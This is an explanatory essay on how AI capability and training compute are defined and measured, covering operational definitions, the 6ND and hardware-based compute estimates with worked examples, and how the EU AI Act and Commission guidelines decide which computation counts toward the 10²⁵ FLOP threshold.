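# How AI capability and training compute are defined and measured

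## What it means to define a quantity by how it is measured

Capability and training compute are two of the quantities people use most often to describe progress in artificial intelligence. Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce the system. Companies publish figures for both, researchers plot one against the other, and several laws attach duties to systems whose training compute exceeds a given level. There is no ready-made way to measure either quantity, so people have had to define their own procedures, and these differ.

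Take two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each of which has built a language model. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Both companies begin with *pre-training*: they cut an enormous quantity of text into words and fragments of words, called *tokens*, and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Then comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the parameters towards whatever earned high scores. Producing those attempts is *inference*, which means running a model to get output without changing its parameters. All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or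 multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed.)

Alder used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Birch used 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵. Under the heading "training compute", Alder publishes only its pre-training figure, 4 × 10²⁵, while Birch publishes the sum of the two stages, 5 × 10²⁵. Birch used less computation than Alder whether one counts pre-training alone or both stages for both companies, but anyone who compares the two reports will conclude that Birch used more.

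The word "capability" can mislead in the same way. Suppose both companies report 70 per cent on the same *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Alder gave its model one attempt at each task, while Birch gave its model ten and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The two companies measured different things, though neither lied.

### Bridgman's proposal

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, met this problem in his laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, at which every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new gauges, and then to ask how he knew what pressure he had reached. Einstein's work on relativity pushed him in the same direction. It showed that the claim that two distant events happen at the same time, which physicists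 had always assumed was simply true or false, has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies how to check it.

Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, as something that flows evenly without regard to anything external. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) objected that such a definition gives no assurance that anything in nature has those properties. He wanted physicists to define a concept by what they do when they measure it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The term *operational definition* comes from this idea and means a definition that fixes a quantity by the procedure for measuring it.

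His main example was length. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times it fits. The rod has to be at its standard temperature and must not be a magnet, and a vertical rod needs a correction for the distortion that gravity causes. A rod is impractical for a large tract of land, so surveyors measure one baseline with a tape, sight distant points from its two ends, and calculate the other distances from the angles. Unlike measuring with a rod, this calculation requires assuming that light travels in straight lines and that the geometry of light beams is Euclidean. Scientists can infer the distance to the moon from the time a light signal takes to travel there and back.

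Measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with a light signal are different operations, so by Bridgman's rule they define different concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls them "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman accepted a single word for both as long as the procedures gave the same number, within experimental error, wherever both applied. He regarded this as a convenience that might fail.

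The moving streetcar in his book shows how two ways of measuring length can agree in some cases and not in others. One is to climb aboard and measure the car with a metre stick. Einstein's is to station observers with synchronised clocks along the route, find the two who are level with the car's ends at the same instant, and measure the distance between them. The two procedures agree for a parked car but give different lengths for a car at enormous speed, because only Einstein's length depends on the speed. Agreement over the familiar range is thus weak evidence of agreement outside it, which is a concern for anyone who applies a measure of AI to systems much larger or stronger than those it was designed for.

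### The objection, and a more moderate view

Taken literally, the proposal implies that a procedure can never mismeasure the quantity it defines. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 1972 that, on the extreme view, it makes no sense to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because the definition already makes it valid. Yet scientists routinely ask that question. They treat the ruler and the light signal as two ways of measuring the same length, look for the mistake when the results disagree, and replace old procedures with more accurate ones. Realists about measurement hold that quantities exist whether or not anyone measures them, and argue that words like "accuracy" and "error" make little sense otherwise.

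The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected that defining a new concept for every measurement procedure would leave science with countless concepts of length and temperature and no simple laws to connect them. He also observed that scientists often revise their original test for a term as they learn more of the laws that involve it. A strict operationalist would have to say that each revision introduces a new concept instead of correcting the test for the old one.

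Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Bridgman, who never denied that two procedures might measure the same thing. As the entry on operationalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that somebody had to demonstrate that they did, with numerical agreement as the minimum condition. That seems a reasonable burden of proof. The claim that a concept means nothing beyond its operations is much harder to defend. Bridgman himself gave it up, and in 1938 he called it "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

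A more modest view is that an operational definition fixes part of a concept's meaning and leaves the rest open to other uses of the word, to theory and to later discoveries. Hempel argued, according to the teaching notes *Operationism*, that any set of testing operations works only within a limited range of conditions and so can provide only a "partial interpretation" of a term. Uljana Feest, a philosopher who has studied the history of psychology, thinks that most early operationist psychologists never believed anything stronger and were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage".

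Feest gives the example of implicit memory in an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Psychologists found that under certain conditions people did badly on ordinary recall tests but well on priming tests, which detect the influence of an earlier experience on a later response. They inferred a distinct kind of memory. Nobody yet had a well-developed concept of it, and "what priming tests reveal" served as a preliminary description. Researchers could work from that description and eventually develop different tests of the same thing.

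Psychologists call the property that a test is meant to measure a *construct*. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes the standard textbook case, in which a researcher who cannot measure anger directly records loudness of voice or blood pressure instead. Anger is the construct, and the loudness reading is only a score, which can be low even when the person is furious. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its users say it measures. For a strict operationalist, the question of validity cannot come up, but on the moderate view it is probably the most important question to ask about a test.

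*AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo, treats the evaluation of AI systems as a problem of inference. Reasoning, planning and safety are constructs, and a model's answers on a benchmark are evidence about them. The evidence is never conclusive, because different underlying structures can produce the same pattern of answers. Evaluators therefore need several kinds of evidence for validity, such as whether the tasks cover the subject and whether scores correlate with other results that should depend on the same ability. A company can define "reasoning" as its model's score on one benchmark, but this becomes a problem when someone uses that score to draw a conclusion about reasoning in general. The definition is also open to a separate charge of circularity.

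Training compute is easier to define than capability. Once people agree on which stages to include, the chips performed a definite number of operations, and engineers can check one method of estimating that number against another. Alder and Birch differed only over what to include, whereas two laboratories that disagree about capability may not agree on what they are trying to measure.

### Counts, derived quantities and indices

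Measures also produce numbers in different ways. The simplest is a direct count, such as the number of eggs in a box. The only choice is what to include, for example whether a cracked egg counts.

A *derived quantity* is one that people compute from other measured quantities by a known relation. The usual example is density, which is mass divided by volume. Density is useful because a small piece of iron and a large one have the same density at the same temperature, so it describes iron rather than the particular sample. Some derivations depend much more on theory. Bridgman discusses the distance between planes of atoms in a crystal, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres, which physicists calculated by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. They had not measured the distance directly, but they had confidence in it because they could use it with the crystal's density to work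 out the weights of the atoms, and then use those weights to predict the densities of other crystals, which they could measure.

A *composite index* is one number made by combining several indicators with weights that somebody has chosen or fitted to data. Suppose a school grade combines an examination and coursework. Anna scores 80 in the examination and 60 in coursework, and Ben scores 65 and 78. If the examination has 60 per cent of the weight, Anna's grade is 72 and Ben's is 70.2. If it has 40 per cent, Anna's is 68 and Ben's is 72.8, so the choice of weights determines who ranks higher. Density involves no such choice, because nobody decides how much mass should matter relative to volume. An index can still be useful, since a school needs some way to sum up a year's work, but whoever publishes one should give readers the weights and the reason for them.

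### What the numbers allow people to say

Measures also differ in which statements their numbers support. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured. Three of his scale types are relevant here.

| Scale | Example | Statements it permits | Harmless changes to the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
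| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | "higher" | any renumbering that keeps the order |
| Interval | temperature in degrees Celsius | "higher", "twice the gap" | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant |
| Ratio | mass in kilograms | "higher", "twice the gap", "twice as much" | multiplying by a positive number |

The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness. A geologist could renumber the hardest mineral from 10 to 40 and every comparison would still be correct, so the size of the gap between 9 and 10 means nothing. On the Celsius scale, the step from 30 to 50 degrees is twice the step from 20 to 30, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. But 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because both scales put zero at an arbitrary point. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Mass has a true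 zero, so a four-kilogram bag holds twice as much as a two-kilogram bag in any unit. Counts of separate objects also have a natural unit, so they cannot be rescaled.

A model that solves 60 out of 100 benchmark tasks has solved twice as many as a model that solves 30, but it is not necessarily twice as capable. The extra 30 tasks might require slightly more ability or a great deal more, and a reader cannot tell which from the percentage alone. Truong and Koyejo complain that leaderboards, the public rankings of models, give scores without specifying the scale on which they are defined. For an index that combines many benchmarks, the type of scale depends on how the benchmarks are combined.

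### Two senses of "primary measure"

People who argue over whether a number should be the "primary measure" of AI progress may mean one of two things. In the decision sense, a primary measure is the one people base a report or decision on. Doctors running a clinical trial, for instance, name one primary outcome before they begin so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards. In the strict sense, a primary measure is one that people can define without using any other quantity.

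The strict sense is close to what the physicist Norman Campbell in 1920 called "fundamental" measurement. Campbell's model was length. Rods can be ordered from shorter to longer and laid end to end, so adding their lengths corresponds to physically joining them. Weight works the same way, because objects can be put together in one pan of a balance. Density is derived rather than fundamental, because finding it requires measuring mass and volume first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement points out that whether a quantity is fundamental depends on the available procedures, not on the quantity itself, so a derived quantity can become fundamental if somebody discovers a suitable new operation.

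A quantity can easily fit one sense and not the other. Body-mass index is derived, because it is weight divided by the square of height, yet a clinic may use it alone to decide who qualifies for a treatment. The same clinic would never decide by height alone, even though height is fundamental.

Campbell used the strict sense to argue that psychologists could not fundamentally measure sensations such as loudness, since nobody can lay one sensation end to end with another. The same objection would apply to the abilities of AI models, but a 1964 result by R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey weakens it. They showed that, under certain conditions, a researcher can construct additive scales for two attributes at once by observing only the order of their joint effects. For example, a researcher could construct scales for temperature and pressure by ranking the volumes of a gas under different combinations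 of the two, without laying anything end to end or already having a way to measure volume.

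## Counting the operations used in training

The operations used in training can in principle be counted directly, but developers rarely have an exact tally of what their chips did. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that the two usual methods only approximate the number of operations, because driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect it. One method starts from the model's design and the other from the chips that trained it.

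### Starting from the model's design

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the software multiplies each incoming number by a parameter and adds the result to a running total. Each parameter therefore requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token in the *forward pass*, the computation that turns the input into a prediction.

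Training also needs a *backward pass*, in which the software works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains why this costs twice as much. At every layer of the model, the software has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry on to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the backward pass costs about 4N. The two passes together cost 6N per token, and training on D tokens costs

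C ≈ 6ND

Researchers usually credit this rule to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, since it requires only the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens.

The rule mainly omits part of the work of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones in its *context*, the stretch of text it can take into account. Comparing tokens takes operations that involve no parameters, so N doesn't reflect them. In Kaplan and colleagues' count for a model of standard shape, the ratio of these extra operations to the rest is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside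 the model. With a width of 8,192 and a context of 8,192 tokens, the extra operations add about 8 per cent. With a context of 131,072 tokens at the same width, they add 133 per cent, and 6ND misses more than half of the total.

The correction for attention has two versions. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula from Google's PaLM model in which the attention term is twice as large as Kaplan and colleagues'. The larger term counts comparisons between every token and the whole context, although a language model only has to compare each token with the tokens before it, which on average make up about half the context.

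For most large models, the error has been modest. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in more detail for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals from 1 per cent below 6ND to 10 per cent above it. For an older model, Gopher, they counted 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while its developers had published 5.76 × 10²³. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the simple rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed count, a gap of about 6 per cent, even though about 5 per cent of the model's training used texts of around 131,000 tokens. The error is larger for small, narrow models. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), the token comparisons take 26.5 per cent of all operations in a model with 130 million parameters and a context of only 4,096 tokens.

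N also needs a definition, because studies count parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included them. As a result, "parameters" and "compute" meant slightly different quantities in the two studies. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists this among the differences between them. The choice hardly matters for large models, because embeddings are a small share of their parameters.

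### Starting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform in theory. *Utilisation* is the fraction of that speed it achieves. This is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for results of other calculations. Language-model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues.

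Suppose a developer trains a model on 6,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is 6,000 × 2.592 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is almost the same as the total for the 70-billion-parameter model above, so the two calculations could describe the same run. At 20 per cent utilisation, the hardware total would be 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60 per cent it would be 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

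The estimate therefore depends on how the developer obtains the utilisation figure, which is usually *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, defines MFU as the model's operations per second divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. For recordings of GPU activity, however, its software estimates the operations from the model's design, including the number of active parameters, instead of counting them. The basic estimate is 6N operations per token.

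This makes the two methods less independent than they look. If utilisation is calculated as 6N times the tokens processed per second, divided by the chips' combined peak speed, then multiplying it by that peak speed and the training time gives 6ND again. A developer who gets the same answer both ways may have confirmed only that the calculations are consistent. The numerical agreement that Bridgman asked for is informative only if neither result is derived from the other. A better check would use operation counts recorded by the system itself, as *CCL-Bench 1.0* does for Google's TPU chips.

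### Both methods on a real run

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains enough detail to try both methods. Beam is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. It has 501.3 billion parameters, but each token uses only 23.4 billion. Pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

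Utilisation averaged 18 per cent over the steps that the chips executed. Moreover, only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went on steps that survived into the final model. The rest went on crashes, restarts, work that had to start again from the last saved copy, and periods when the company used the cluster for something else. Here is what the two methods give, with the arithmetic done from the published figures:

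| Method | Assumption | Pre-training total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | active parameters only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6ND | all parameters | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | 18% utilisation, 77% productive time | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware | 40% utilisation throughout | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

Using all the parameters wrongly inflates the total here by a factor of 21, because the inactive experts do no arithmetic for a given token. With the right inputs, the methods differ by roughly 8 per cent, but this is mostly a test of consistency, since Reflection AI calculates its utilisation from six operations per active parameter. The last row is more worrying, because someone who knew the exact number of chips and the exact duration, and assumed an ordinary utilisation of 40 per cent, would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of three.

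The operations used in reinforcement learning are even harder to count. Reflection AI ran it for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, none of which appears in the table. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated its attempts at tasks, so about four-fifths of the chips were doing inference. The training software often reports no utilisation for that part. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with smaller models, calculates its compute from utilisation during the updates and explicitly excludes the operations that generated the attempts. Using the same method for Beam would leave out the work of most of the chips.

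### Operations that the methods treat differently

The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called *activations*. These can take up more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the count from 6N to 8N operations per token, an increase of one-third. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, found that recomputing only the activations that took a lot of memory to store but few operations to calculate added 2.7 per cent to the operation count for a model like GPT-3 and 1.6 per cent for a larger one.

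They therefore distinguish MFU, which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, from *hardware FLOP utilisation*, which counts every operation the chips performed. If the 40 per cent in the earlier example were hardware utilisation with full recomputation, a quarter of the 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations would be repeats, leaving 4.7 × 10²⁴ to compare with 6ND. Both counts are valid, but a developer who publishes one has to say which it is.

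Some models are also *sparse* in a finer way than a mixture of experts. Their developers set half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern, and suitable chips skip the zeros. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters, by reducing N in the first method and using the matching peak speed in the second. Using a peak speed for sparse arithmetic for an ordinary run would make the total too high.

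An operation counts as one FLOP whatever its numerical precision. But chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the operations they can perform per second. If the developer in the hardware example switched to 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed would double, and the same chips over the same 30 days at the same utilisation would perform 1.24 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 6.2 × 10²⁴. A FLOP total is therefore a poor guide to cost. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit.

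The utilisation and the peak speed must also refer to the same number format. *CCL-Bench 1.0* calculates utilisation by dividing by the chip's peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit format. Multiplying that percentage by an 8-bit peak speed would give double the correct total.

Erben and colleagues make one exception to their own rule, for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They think it could lower the estimate from 6ND to 0.16ND. They get this figure by comparing energy use, which is 7.66 picojoules for a conventional pair of operations and 0.20 for BitNet's. But energy per operation doesn't measure how many operations were performed, and by the same logic an 8-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one. They also advise calculating the operations such models actually perform, which seems much sounder, though someone would still have to decide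 whether a binary operation counts as a floating-point operation.

### The Commission's 30 per cent margin

In the European Union, these choices have legal consequences, because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) describes both methods and lets developers use either of them or another method. The estimate must be, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and the developer must document the method, assumptions and uncertainty. Operations count equally at every precision, and developers may leave out those used to recompute activations. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

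A margin of 30 per cent means that a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A company with good records can meet this standard, but it is hard to meet using a typical value for utilisation. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA's H100, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilisation was 30 per cent, the total was about 4 × 10²³, some 40 per cent lower.

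The annex also appears to contain a mistake in its condition for using the 6ND approximation. It allows the approximation for "large" models, defined as those whose number of parameters is significantly greater than one-twelfth of their context length. Kaplan and colleagues instead compared the model's width with one-twelfth of the context length. Under their condition, a model with a billion parameters and a width of 2,048 qualifies only if its context is well below 24,576 tokens. The Commission's version excludes practically no models, since the same model would qualify even with a context of hundreds of millions of tokens.

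Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators. It is simple, it works whatever training technique the developer used, and it doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. But records of chip use can't separate two programs running on the same chip and don't cover chips that belong to somebody else. Counting from the design can assign operations to particular stages of training, which matters if the law includes only some stages.

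For 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. They call such estimates comparable, which is fair for plotting growth over many orders of magnitude. The difference matters more when the allowed margin is 30 per cent. If a developer reports the lower of two estimates and the one 1.4 times as high is correct, the report is outside that margin.

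The guidance suggests that developers use both methods and take the harmonic mean, an average weighted towards the smaller number. For Beam, the harmonic mean of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the mistaken 1.05 × 10²⁵ is 5.1 × 10²⁴, compared with 6.9 × 10²⁴ for an ordinary average. The lower result is more accurate here because the higher number is wrong. When the lower number is wrong, using the harmonic mean makes a regulator more likely to miss a model that belongs above the threshold. A threefold disagreement is also a reason to look for the faulty input before averaging.

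### Estimating runs that developers don't disclose

Developers seldom report training compute, and those who do often don't explain how they estimated it. Outsiders use the same two formulas and have to find or estimate any missing figures. For example, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, took its compute figures for Gopher and Chinchilla from private correspondence and those for GPT-3 from the developers' paper. For GPT-2, the researchers used 6ND with 28 billion tokens, a number they inferred by comparing GPT-2's training text with GPT-3's. They had no figure for GPT-4.

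Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed, and differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close either estimate is to the true number of operations.

The error can be larger when less is known. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An outsider who knew only that, and assumed the usual ranges of two to four months of training and 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, would put the total between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a sixfold range, and the European threshold falls inside it. A reliable figure for the duration would narrow the range to threefold.

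The uncertainty also affects counts of models. When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and listed another 126 as possibly above that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The uncertain cases were more than a third of all the candidates.

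None of these works gives the total training compute for a closed frontier model of 2026. Estimating it without the developer's records means guessing either the active parameters and tokens, or the chips, time and utilisation, and then adding an amount for reinforcement learning. The amount for reinforcement learning may be the hardest to guess. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute allocation, and that reinforcement learning had taken a significant portion of DeepSeek's total.

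## Which computation counts as training

Even perfect records of what the chips did are not enough to determine a model's training compute, because someone still has to decide which operations count as training. A third imaginary company, Cedar, has such records. It used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁴ to produce *synthetic data*, which is training text written by a model instead of by people. Together these come to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵. Leaving out either reinforcement learning or synthetic data would put Cedar below it.

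### The European rule

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions and very large or small values. Read literally, "assignment" would include storing a value, but the Commission's formulas follow the usual practice of counting only arithmetic.

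Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, "cumulative" compute includes whatever the developer uses to try to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, *fine-tuning* (further training of a model that has already learned from a large dataset) and the production of synthetic data. The European Commission's guidelines broaden this into a rule that the *provider*, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, particularly any that contributes directly to parameter updates.

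A computation can count as training under one of these formulations but not the other. A company that fine-tunes its model to refuse dangerous requests may not intend to enhance any capability, but the Commission counts the fine-tuning because it changes the parameters. The phrase "prior to deployment" also seems to exclude training after release, but the Commission tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life and to notify it if the model crosses the threshold later. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide authoritatively which computation counts.

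The Commission also gives examples of what does and doesn't count towards 10²⁵:

| Compute used for | Counts? | Commission's reason, where it gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | The developer needed the discarded samples to select the good ones |
| Training existing parameters that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | |
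| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No | |
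| Training a separate model that grades attempts in reinforcement learning | No | |

The list is open to revision, and the Commission says that a complete one isn't feasible because methods change so quickly.

The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. To meet the criterion, a model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because it is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be.

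For models without systemic risk, however, the Commission defines "training compute" as only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Developers can therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data when checking a small model against the 10²³ FLOP threshold, but must include it when checking a large model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Bridgman held that quantities measured by different operations should have different names, which would require two terms here.

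A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The provider can then argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, for example by submitting benchmark results, but it has the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's 2026 amendment of the Act postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models in force, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

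### Synthetic data

Suppose that a model with 500 billion parameters generated 2 trillion tokens for Cedar. At two operations per parameter for each token, the total is 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cedar then kept only the best tenth of the text. If it counted only the computation for the text it kept, this entry would fall to 2 × 10²³ and Cedar's total to 8.7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The Commission rules this out. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

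Developers can fairly object that this compute is hard to track. Pre-training is one large job on one group of chips, but synthetic data may come from many small jobs that different teams ran over several years, often for other models. Some of it may come from another company's model, in which case the developer knows how many tokens it bought but not how many operations each one took. If Cedar knew only that its supplier's model had between 100 and 500 billion active parameters, the entry would range from 4 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the total from 8.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so Cedar could not tell which side of the threshold it was on.

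The Commission has a legal reason to include synthetic data anyway, since the recital names it. Its general principle also supports including it, because text that a strong model has written and a filter has selected can improve a new model, so the compute behind that text contributed to the new model's capabilities. If that compute didn't count, a company could use less compute for training and more for preparing the training text, and report a lower figure for an equally capable model. This seems a good enough reason to make large developers log their generation jobs from now on, but a weaker reason to expect an accurate figure for data made years ago.

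The exemption for public data answers part of the objection, because a developer who collects text from the web can't know how much of it a model wrote. But the exemption depends on whether the data is public, not on who generated it. If Cedar had published its synthetic text before training on it, the same model would have a cumulative total of 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reuse can also lead to overcounting. If Cedar trains three models on one private dataset, the natural reading of the rule is that each model's total includes the full 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That makes sense for judging each model separately, but adding the three totals to find how much computation Cedar used would count the dataset three times.

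### Attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material by attempting problems. Cedar's model has 100 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write and about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP to use in an update. Suppose the model wrote 4.5 trillion tokens and the software used 1 trillion of them for updates. It might have dropped the others because, for instance, every attempt at a problem succeeded, so comparing them would teach the model nothing. Writing took 9 × 10²³ FLOP and the updates took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If only the updates count, Cedar's total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, again below the threshold.

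The Commission doesn't mention these attempts in its guidelines, but they fit its rule for synthetic data because they are private text that a model generated for training. Under that rule, the dropped attempts count too. The attempts also clearly contribute to the model's capabilities, since the software couldn't calculate the updates without them. It is less clear whether they contribute "directly" to parameter updates, which is the test for models without systemic risk.

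Developers may leave out the compute used to train a *reward model*, a separate model that grades the attempts. The exemption doesn't cover running the reward model, so the general rule seems to include that compute, which can be substantial when a large reward model reads trillions of tokens.

These questions will matter more as companies use more of their compute for reinforcement learning. The share of operations used to write attempts depends mainly on how many attempts the software discards. If it uses every token once, writing accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25 per cent. If it uses one token in ten, writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used for updates, or 77 per cent of the total.

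### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger model, the parent. Under the Commission's rule, the student's total includes the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent. For example, if a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent, 5 × 10²³ to generate private training data with it, and 4 × 10²⁴ to train a student on that data, the student's total is 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than half the threshold, although the parent's training compute was six times the threshold.

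A student's total is different if it starts from the parent's parameters instead of training on the parent's outputs. Developers sometimes make a small model by removing parts of a large one and training what remains. The Commission counts the compute that produced any parameters a model starts from, so this student's total would include the parent's 6 × 10²⁵. Two students of the same parent could therefore have similar abilities but totals that differ by a factor of more than ten.

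There are good reasons not to always count the parent model's training compute. Many models learn from text written by a larger model, and a student trained on only a few thousand of its answers would be assigned all of the larger model's compute. But excluding that compute leaves strong student models below the threshold, and the Commission would have to designate them on other grounds.

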